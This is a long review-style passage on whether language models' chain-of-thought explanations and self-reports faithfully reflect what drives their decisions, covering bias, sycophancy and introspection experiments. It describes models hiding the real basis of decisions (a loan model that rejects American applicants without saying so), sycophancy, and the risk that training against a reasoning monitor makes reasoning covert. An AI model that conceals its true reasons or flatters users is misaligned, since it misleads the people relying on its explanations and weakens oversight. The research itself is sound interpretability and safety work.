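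The method changes one concept at a time, so it has trouble with concepts that tend to occur together, and it relies on GPT-4o to make clean edits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a wider objection to faithfulness tests: a model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same prompt. Repeated sampling largely solves that problem, but it doesn't address the paper's other point, that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. A model asked to explain its decision may therefore decide for different reasons than it would have if nobody had asked.

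### A loan model that learned nationality

In these studies, nobody outside the companies knew where the models' habits came from. *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a preliminary write-up, describes an experiment in which the researchers set the reward themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion weights, to assess invented applications for a $5,000 loan. The model wrote its reasoning and then a recommendation. It was rewarded for using the right format and for making the "correct" decision, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The applicants' other details, such as income and age, were random, and the reward did not encourage the model to hide anything.

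The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, about as often as before training, usually in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

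The researchers then tested whether the reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning as it was, and had the model produce the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality evidently biased the reasoning, which then determined the recommendation.

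A commenter objected that the model may have made its decision before writing any reasoning, then read the verdict back from that text because this was easier than looking up one word in the application. When the researchers let the model add to the frozen reasoning, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%, so nationality still had some direct influence. Either way, a chain of thought can help cause a decision without revealing what biased it.

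A model also doesn't need a motive to leave nationality out of its reasons. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does, so if a chat model hardly ever cites nationality in loan decisions, training has almost nothing to strengthen. The researchers saw signs of this when they repeated the experiment with other attributes. Citing an attribute became somewhat more common if it had been correlated with correct decisions before training, and rarer otherwise.

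The model discussed income constantly, unlike the other factors. In one version, the researchers rewarded it for approving only people who spent more than they earned. The model then called small surpluses too thin to support a loan and small deficits negligible. The judge, which read one response at a time, counted income as an openly stated reason. Only someone who compared several responses would have noticed that the model was applying the criterion backwards.

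### When reasoning and decision agree

A chain of thought that shows no bias is only weak evidence that the answer is unbiased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in both the reasoning and the output of five models, and found that the correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, in models that process images as well as text. The reasoning and the final answer nearly always matched, in that either both were sycophantic or neither was. Their rates of sycophancy differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points after one message from the user and 0.77 after several. This agreement is a weaker property than the one at issue here, although the paper calls it faithfulness and its results seem to point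 the other way. The loan model's reasoning also supported its recommendations, but it never revealed why the model rejected Americans.

A model's decision can also look fair until someone tries to change it. In October 2026 the research institute Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, released *FairStress*, a benchmark with 300 scenarios in which a model chooses between two people, for instance two patients who need the last dose of a scarce drug. The benchmark then adds a persuasive remark, such as that a senior leader has recommended Candidate B, and checks whether the model changes its choice. Each remark has a matching version that favours the other candidate. Varying the remarks and the candidates' identities produces more than 13 million test cases.

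Without demographic information, the models behaved almost identically across equivalent versions. The more explicit the candidates' identities became, the more the models' behaviour depended on which group an argument favoured. Ai2 found such differences in both open and commercial models, as well as differences in how models explained decisions involving demographic information.

Ai2's standard is that equally good arguments should work equally well for every group. This is hard to dispute when the argument is a tip from a senior leader. But some of the remarks appeal to historical disadvantage, which is a better argument for some groups than for others, and Ai2 acknowledges that people with a different idea of fairness might want a model to consider that disadvantage.

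### Consulting a copy that never saw the fact

A person who wants to judge an applicant fairly may try to imagine what they would have decided without knowing the applicant's race, but people are bad at this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether language models are any better.

They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset used by Tamkin and colleagues, each calling for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a promotion. They made eight versions of each scenario by combining two genders with four racial or ethnic groups, and a ninth, blind version that left out both facts and used "they". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, they recorded the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no".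 The blind version shows what the model decides without the information about gender and race, so the difference in log-odds between it and another version measures how far that information moved each decision.

Christian and Mazor then tried several instructions. They also put a version without race and gender into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The average distances from the blind decision were as follows.

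| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every method tested made the results worse by this measure, and directly asking the model to imagine not knowing had the worst effect. A shift of 3.85 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 47, but if the probability of "yes" is already 99%, that raises it only to 99.98%. Some of the extra distance may come simply from adding sentences, since any change of wording can move these scores.

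The same instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but they sometimes reversed the bias in individual scenarios. An investigator who looked only at averages would have missed the reversals and called the instructions a partial success. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67, but disfavoured them by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it didn't know their gender.

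Unlike a person, a model can put a question to a copy of itself that has never seen the fact it is supposed to ignore. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%, and neither redacted the prompts perfectly. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them.

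Christian and Mazor gave the models a properly blind answer to see what they would do with it. Both models mostly adopted it. Their decisions were then closer to the blind ones than they had been with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

A model can test how a fact affects its decision by giving a copy of itself the same case without that fact. The copy has the same weights, so comparing the two decisions reveals the fact's influence even if the model can't report it. This doesn't require introspection. To imagine its decision without the fact, the model would need an accurate picture of how much the fact affects its judgement, as it would to explain the decision faithfully. The comparison is a counterfactual test and has the usual limits of such tests.

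The results for sycophancy were less clear. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, and gave the models both sides' accounts in full. They changed only the labels, presenting each account sometimes as the user's and sometimes as the opponent's. Labelling a position as the user's raised its log-odds by 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 sided against the user on average.

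Giving a model the verdict of a copy that saw only labels like "Person D" and "Person Q" reduced the model's bias but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased verdict and overrode it. That inference may be too strong, because the labels "my side" and "their side" were still in the prompt when the model decided whether to accept the verdict. They could have biased this decision as they did the original one, without the model acknowledging it.

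### What stated reasons can still reveal

In many of these experiments, the model can act on the influence without writing any intermediate steps, for example by copying an answer from a tag or approving every Canadian. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues argued that harder tasks are different, because a model that can't do the necessary computation silently has to do it in the chain of thought, where people can read it. They tested this by giving Gemini models hints that encoded the wrong answer in a calculation.

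Dhoot and colleagues found the same effect in most of their eleven models. When using the hint required arithmetic, silent hint-following fell nearly to the level without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but almost always said so. The experiment can't show whether the other models were unable to decode the hints or less willing to use them once they had to spell out what they were doing.

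Dhoot and colleagues also encoded hints in other ways, including as logic puzzles and long multiplication, and measured how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode them. The models mostly decoded the hints openly in their chain of thought, even when they could have done so silently. The rate at which they followed a hint silently never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and puzzle type. Because the models were not forced to be open, the researchers warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

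This is reassuring about elaborate schemes but much less so about bias. A preference for one nationality, or for applicants without employment gaps, needs no calculation, so a model can act on it without writing anything down.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from asking whether they are useful to someone else. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 models, make decisions about realistic cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two features, with and without its explanation of the original decision. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

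NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, for example, the score is 0.07 / 0.20, or 35%. The score ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

Any sensible explanation might help a little by adding context, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The replacements provided most of the benefit, but the models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models therefore narrowly meet a standard similar to the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, that a report should be better than an outside observer's guess.

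Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint experiments will become useless because better models stop being swayed by hints. GPT-5.5's result in October 2026 suggests that this hasn't happened yet. But they are right that a test built on ordinary cases gives better evidence about ordinary use.

Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the genders were reversed, it swerved into the men.

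When the task was to predict a person's income, changing the person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not, so such cases were not mainly about protected traits. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, though, where their average score was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

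## Models asked to report decision weights set by experimenters

A paired test can show that a model's explanation left out something that changed its decision. A correct explanation is harder to interpret, because the model may have guessed it. A model that says it cares about price when choosing a washing machine is probably right, but anyone could have guessed that. Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers made guesses of this kind and were as accurate as the subjects themselves.

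In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues set a model's preferences at random, so common sense about what buyers want could not help the model describe them. For example, it was as likely to learn to prefer small flats with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. The researchers also asked for choices and for descriptions of preferences in separate conversations, so that the model could not work out its preferences by looking back at its choices.

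### Preferences as numbers

In these experiments a model chooses on behalf of fictional characters, and each character has a weight for every attribute of the thing it is buying. The character's score for an option *x* is

U(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that attribute can take, and *p*ᵢ is the weight, between −100 and 100. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so that decibels and dollars can be added together. The character picks the option with the higher score.

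Suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine and has the three invented weights below.

| Attribute and range | Weight | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 40–80 dB | −50 | 50 dB: −12.5 | 70 dB: −37.5 |
| Price, $400–$1,200 | +100 | $600: +25 | $1,000: +75 |
| Capacity, 5–10 kg | +20 | 9 kg: +16 | 6 kg: +4 |
| Score | | 28.5 | 41.5 |

Gregor buys machine B, which is louder, smaller and $400 more expensive. Nobody would guess this from what people usually want in a washing machine.

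The training examples show the model only the options and the character's choice, never the weights. To find out which weights the model has actually learned, researchers give it new pairs of options and fit a logistic regression to its answers:

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two options on the 0-to-1 scale. For Gregor's machines, the differences are −0.5 for noise, −0.5 for price and 0.6 for capacity. The fitted weights *w*ᵢ describe the model's actual choices, including any mistakes it makes about the character. An accurate self-report should match these weights, even where they differ from the ones the experimenters intended.

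### What GPT-4o could report

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each of 100 characters. Each character chose between items of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor, and each kind had five attributes. On new choices, the weights the models had learned correlated with the weights the experimenters had set at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

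The researchers then asked each model to imagine making a decision as one of the characters and to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten answers per character. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Neither model had learned the random weights perfectly, so each could have kept some of its old common-sense preferences and reported those correctly by guessing. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the versions of both models from before fine-tuning. These versions' answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing explains very little of the result. The fine-tuned models' reports are still far from precise, since a correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights.

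The researchers then fine-tuned the models a second time, on correct reports for 50 of the characters, and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the two halves swapped and averaged the results. This training raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, which is within the range that Morris, Carlson and colleagues found for people choosing homes and films.

The gain also carried over to characters that neither round of training had covered, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Nobody had set these weights, and the models relied on their own ideas of what each character would like, so this test is closer to looking for a natural bias. But without random weights, a model could choose Valjean's cereal and describe his tastes from the same common-sense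 picture of him. The extra training may also partly have taught the models how to use the scale.

### Choosing well before reporting well

OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't see how it produces these reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They left each original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the network's computation. The training data again consisted only of choices, for 100 characters with five decision weights each.

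Atkinson and colleagues measured decision performance as the correlation between the intended weights and the weights inferred from the model's choices. They measured report accuracy as the correlation between the inferred weights and the weights the model states. They call this "faithfulness", but a high correlation shows only that the stated and inferred weights match, not that the report is grounded.

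The researchers saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, known as checkpoints, during training. At checkpoint 1000, decision performance was already 0.82, but report accuracy was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and report accuracy to 0.83, even though no training example contained a self-report.

All five models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest had reported their decision weights better than chance. They lost this ability during training, and only the largest began to recover it. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the models had relied on common sense for both their choices and their reports, an approach that stopped working once the preferences were random.

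The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with clearly negative report accuracy, meaning that they tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation, which is that the later layers of these models learn a form of the preference that produces misleading reports.

The long delay between choosing and reporting does not always occur. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, report accuracy stayed fairly high throughout training, possibly because the model can try out a few choices in its chain of thought and infer the decision weights from them. Its reports would then no longer be separate from its choices.

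Google's Gemma 4 models showed no delay either. Their report accuracy sometimes rose together with decision performance but often stayed low. Among 15 training runs, only runs of the 31-billion-parameter model reached both a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a report accuracy of at least 0.8. In every other run with strong decisions, report accuracy was 0.3 or lower.

### Where the network stores a preference

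A network computes its layers in order, so anything layer 50 adds comes too late to affect layer 40. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this is why the early checkpoint chose well but reported badly. A preference stored late in the network can still change the answer from "A" to "B", but if the layers that turn information into descriptions come earlier, they can't use that preference.

To locate the preferences, the researchers used ablation. They removed the adapter from more and more of the network's 64 layers, starting from one end, and watched how the choices and reports changed. The effects appeared five to six layers earlier in checkpoint 3000 than in checkpoint 1000, which suggests that the preferences had moved towards the front of the network. A Gemma 4 adapter that produced accurate reports also stored its preferences in early layers.

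Two thousand steps of training change many things, though, so the move might have accompanied the better reports without causing them. Atkinson and colleagues tested for a causal link more directly with a layer-freezing experiment on the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which has 40 layers. When they trained an adapter on all the layers, the model could not report its preferences accurately. They then retrained it, letting the adapter change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Decision performance still reached at least 0.75, and the reports became much more accurate.

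To rule out the possibility that a smaller adapter is simply better for self-report, the researchers did the reverse, freezing the early layers and training the later ones. Report accuracy was around zero or negative in every version. So models trained on the same examples can learn to make similar choices but differ in whether they can describe their preferences, depending on which layers the training changed.

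### Testing for a shared cause

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that drive the choice should also drive the report. Atkinson and colleagues used this idea to build a test that doesn't require reading the report.

The researchers prepared 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model was built on checkpoint 1000 and the other on checkpoint 3000, and both learned the same new character from the same data through a second, very small adapter. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well but report accuracy was below 0.3 for the checkpoint 1000 model and above 0.9 for the checkpoint 3000 model.

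For each model, they turned the small adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the resulting change in the output. This method is called attribution patching. It gave them one list of scores for choices, **c**, and another for reports, **r**. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (**c** · **r**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**r**‖)

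The similarity between the two patterns is 1 if the same parts of the model matter in the same proportions for reports and choices, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. For choices, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

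Attribution scores only estimate the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched off all but the adapter matrices that mattered most for one task, then ran the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than models that reported inaccurately to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The test can separate groups of models but can't reliably classify a single model. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so many overlapped with those of the inaccurate group. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence for a report, but not a low score as strong evidence against it. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the answer right through some process unconnected to its choices.

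The gap in similarity might also come from some other difference between the checkpoints, because every accurate reporter was built on checkpoint 3000 and every inaccurate one on checkpoint 1000. Atkinson and colleagues ran another analysis that avoids this problem by using only checkpoint 1000, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others. Across the 100 characters, similarity and report accuracy had a correlation of just 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. They call this a sign of life, which seems fair.

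### Could the model be reciting a stored fact?

Training on Macbeth's choices might change how a model chooses condos for Macbeth and, separately, add a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked. Its report would then be accurate but not grounded in how it chooses.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their original paper. Two of them later named the problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025). It occurs when an intervention changes a model's report by a path that bypasses the internal state the report describes. This matters because a stored fact can become outdated. If further training changed how the model chose for Macbeth, the stored fact might still describe the old preference. Training also cannot supply a fact for every new situation someone might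 ask about.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) calls the GPT-4o experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature, but raises the same objection. It also points out that anyone who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate its decision weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues knew the right answers. The model therefore has privileged access only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation.

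For some simpler tendencies, researchers have found a single cause behind both the behaviour and the model's report of it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to prefer risky or safe options. The adapter did little more than add the same vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations. Adding a vector of this kind without the adapter also made the model describe itself as risky or safe. The words closest to the "safe" vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Pushing the activations towards the concept of caution apparently makes the model both choose cautiously and call itself cautious.

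Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found the same for models that had learned to write insecure code. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, so the models were not using a general ability to describe themselves. A constant vector also can't fully explain the results for Atkinson and colleagues' models, because it can't encode 500 different weights.

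In the accurate models, choices and reports depend on many of the same parts of the adapter, which makes it less likely that the reports rely on an entirely separate fact. But both tasks could be using a single stored record of what each character likes. A report based on that record would count as grounded, since the record also drives the choice. It would still miss anything else that influenced a particular decision, such as which option came first in the list. Whether models can ever monitor a decision while making it is part of a wider dispute about introspection.

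Training models to report on themselves may also do more than teach them answers to memorise. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. Their explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the model they were supposed to explain, whereas memorised answers should have fitted the training targets better. The effect appeared only when the target explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour during training.

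### Biases that nobody set

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on past decisions by recruiters who marked applicants down for employment gaps. Once the model predicts those decisions well, the company has little reason to continue training. At that point the model may, like Qwen3 at checkpoint 1000, apply the penalty consistently but be unable to describe it. If the company then asks whether gaps matter, a "no" from the model is very weak evidence that they don't.

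*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lag in a different kind of experiment. The researchers altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked Olmo 3 32B which one they had altered. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier could find the sentence from the model's activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the researchers made the change at layer 0, but 37.7% of the time when they made it at layer 6, so here too the model's ability to report the change depended on where in the network it was made.

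The company's model would also have a harder task than the models in these experiments. Plunkett and colleagues' prompt named the five attributes, so the model only had to put a number on each. Someone looking for an unsuspected bias can't provide such a list. The characters' preferences were also simple weighted sums of the attributes, whereas a real recruiter might count an employment gap against applicants only when the job is senior.

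Models' reports are less reliable when nobody has set the weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the models were choosing fairly systematically. But the attribute a model named as most important was the one with the most weight in the regression only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches were near-ties. In 314 cases where the two attributes differed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the regression's top attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

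Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason. They randomised each hotel's price, guest rating, other features and position in the list. The order of importance implied by the models' reasons roughly matched how much each feature affected their choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But the models cited the hotel's brand too often, given how little it affected their choices. They also favoured the first hotel in the list, an advantage worth about $12 a night on average, and did not mention its position as a reason.

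Models do even worse when asked about their general conduct, such as how often they would give in to a user who wrongly disagrees. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that such self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the models' behavior.

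## Whether self-reports come from access to internal states

Atkinson and colleagues found that models' accurate reports of their choices shared some internal causes with the choices themselves, but those models had gone through thousands of training steps on invented preferences. Researchers disagree about whether models have access to their internal states in ordinary use, partly because they disagree about what introspection is.

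### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan's test requires only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They argue that Gemini passed when it judged its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. When they simply asked for an estimate, Gemini usually denied having a temperature and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. But when Gemini wrote a short sentence and used it to judge whether its temperature was high or low, it could answer correctly. The temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer, so there was a causal link, although it ran through text that anyone could read.

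Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like measuring a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but not by introspection. Hunger is different because, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, people can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

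On the temperature task, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after writing a factual one. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and a different model that read the same sentences did at least as well.

Singh and colleagues also require privileged access, and they add that the report must come from a representation of the model's state as its own. Everything a network produces depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive uses activations that represent positive sentiment, but nobody calls that introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The rule would not be monitoring anything, even though its message would often be true and would have been caused by the alteration.

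This last standard matters more for theories of mind than for finding biases. If a model's report reliably changed whenever the effect of an employment gap changed, an employer could use the report even if a crude mechanism produced it. Privileged access matters more for finding biases, because a report that any outsider could have written after reading the same application gives the employer no new information about the model.

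### Models predicting their own behaviour

If a model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They also fine-tuned a second model on the first one's actual behaviour, so that both had the same evidence. In one comparison, the first model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the second model.

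Singh and colleagues note that the first model may have done this by simulation, running much of the computation that the hypothetical prompt would have triggered. This counts as privileged access, since an outsider can't do it. But a model that simulated its response to a job application would learn only that it would reject the applicant. To learn whether the employment gap was the reason, it would also have to simulate its response to the same application without the gap. The models in Christian and Mazor's experiments were bad at imagining that they lacked a fact.

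The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict a bias, the model's sycophancy. The model itself was right 74.5% of the time, and the other model 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the other model differs from it, in training data or other ways. They controlled for this by including nearly identical models, such as versions of Olmo 2 that started training from different random weights.

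Their test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. A model's own preference between the sentences is

ΔDirect = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

where P is the probability the network assigns to the whole sentence. The researchers also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, and computed a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. If model A can introspect, its ΔMeta should correlate more strongly with its own ΔDirect than with that of a near-twin B.

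An experiment on 21 open models compared their answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. All of the models did better than chance at grammar by either method, but the two methods agreed only weakly within a model (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than this similarity effect would explain. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, had the same result.

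These results don't refute Binder and colleagues, who had trained their models for the task, but they do suggest that some of the reported advantage came from comparing dissimilar models. The grammar test also has a weakness, because a model could correctly answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it has learned about grammar, without introspection.

Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations help others predict their decisions slightly better than replacement explanations do, which they consider evidence of privileged access. The same doubt applies here, because all the replacements came from models of other families. Nobody knows whether an explanation from a nearly identical model would have worked just as well.

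### Inserting a concept into Claude

It is difficult to check a report about an internal state when nobody knows what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by creating the state himself. Lindsey works at Anthropic and so can alter Claude's activations. To make a vector for the word "bread", for example, he recorded the activations when Claude received the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the vector *v* to the activations *h* at one layer,

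*h′* = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the network and asked whether Claude detected one and what it was about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because injecting a "bread" vector also makes a model more likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer the injection from what it had written. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

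Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made Claude more likely to answer "yes". He injected them while asking Claude unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

In one failed trial, Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept was "ocean", so it had shaped the denial itself. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. This version is closer to how an employer would use a model, because a model that screens job applications gets no warning that something may be influencing it.

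Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But when he also added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the visible text. The claim that the word was intentional was still false, since Lindsey had inserted it, so a report can depend on an internal state and still give the wrong explanation for what the model wrote.

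### Detecting that something is odd

Singh and colleagues examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In the first, other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Models did this fairly well, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the network's layers process it. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

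In a similar earlier experiment, models predicted how strongly they would hold on to a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text contradicted it. Llama 3 70B was right in 46% of cases, while a classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right in 50%. The classifier may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

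Concept injection can't fail in this way, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were tampered with" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so Claude's success doesn't show which of them it detects. They added trials with no injection and a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B matched Claude's pattern in the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also reported injected thoughts in many of the obsession trials. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

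Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to irregularity in general. They leave open the possibility that models can introspect, and they think researchers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of interference apart. They couldn't run the test on Claude because outsiders can't alter its activations.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into the largest open versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and looked at cases where the models correctly reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen did this 4,733 times, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, these guesses should have been related to it in meaning.

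In another version, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's previous reply, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect an injection, at every layer tested, so the two abilities seem to depend on different processes. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a person gets a real signal that something has happened but invents an account of what it was.

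Even the signal is less clear than the headline rates suggest. At one of the settings where detection looked most convincing, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%, though both rates were below the detection rate. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. In small models there may be no signal at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that, across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection pushed answers towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount for the question about injected thoughts as for questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

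### How the detection works

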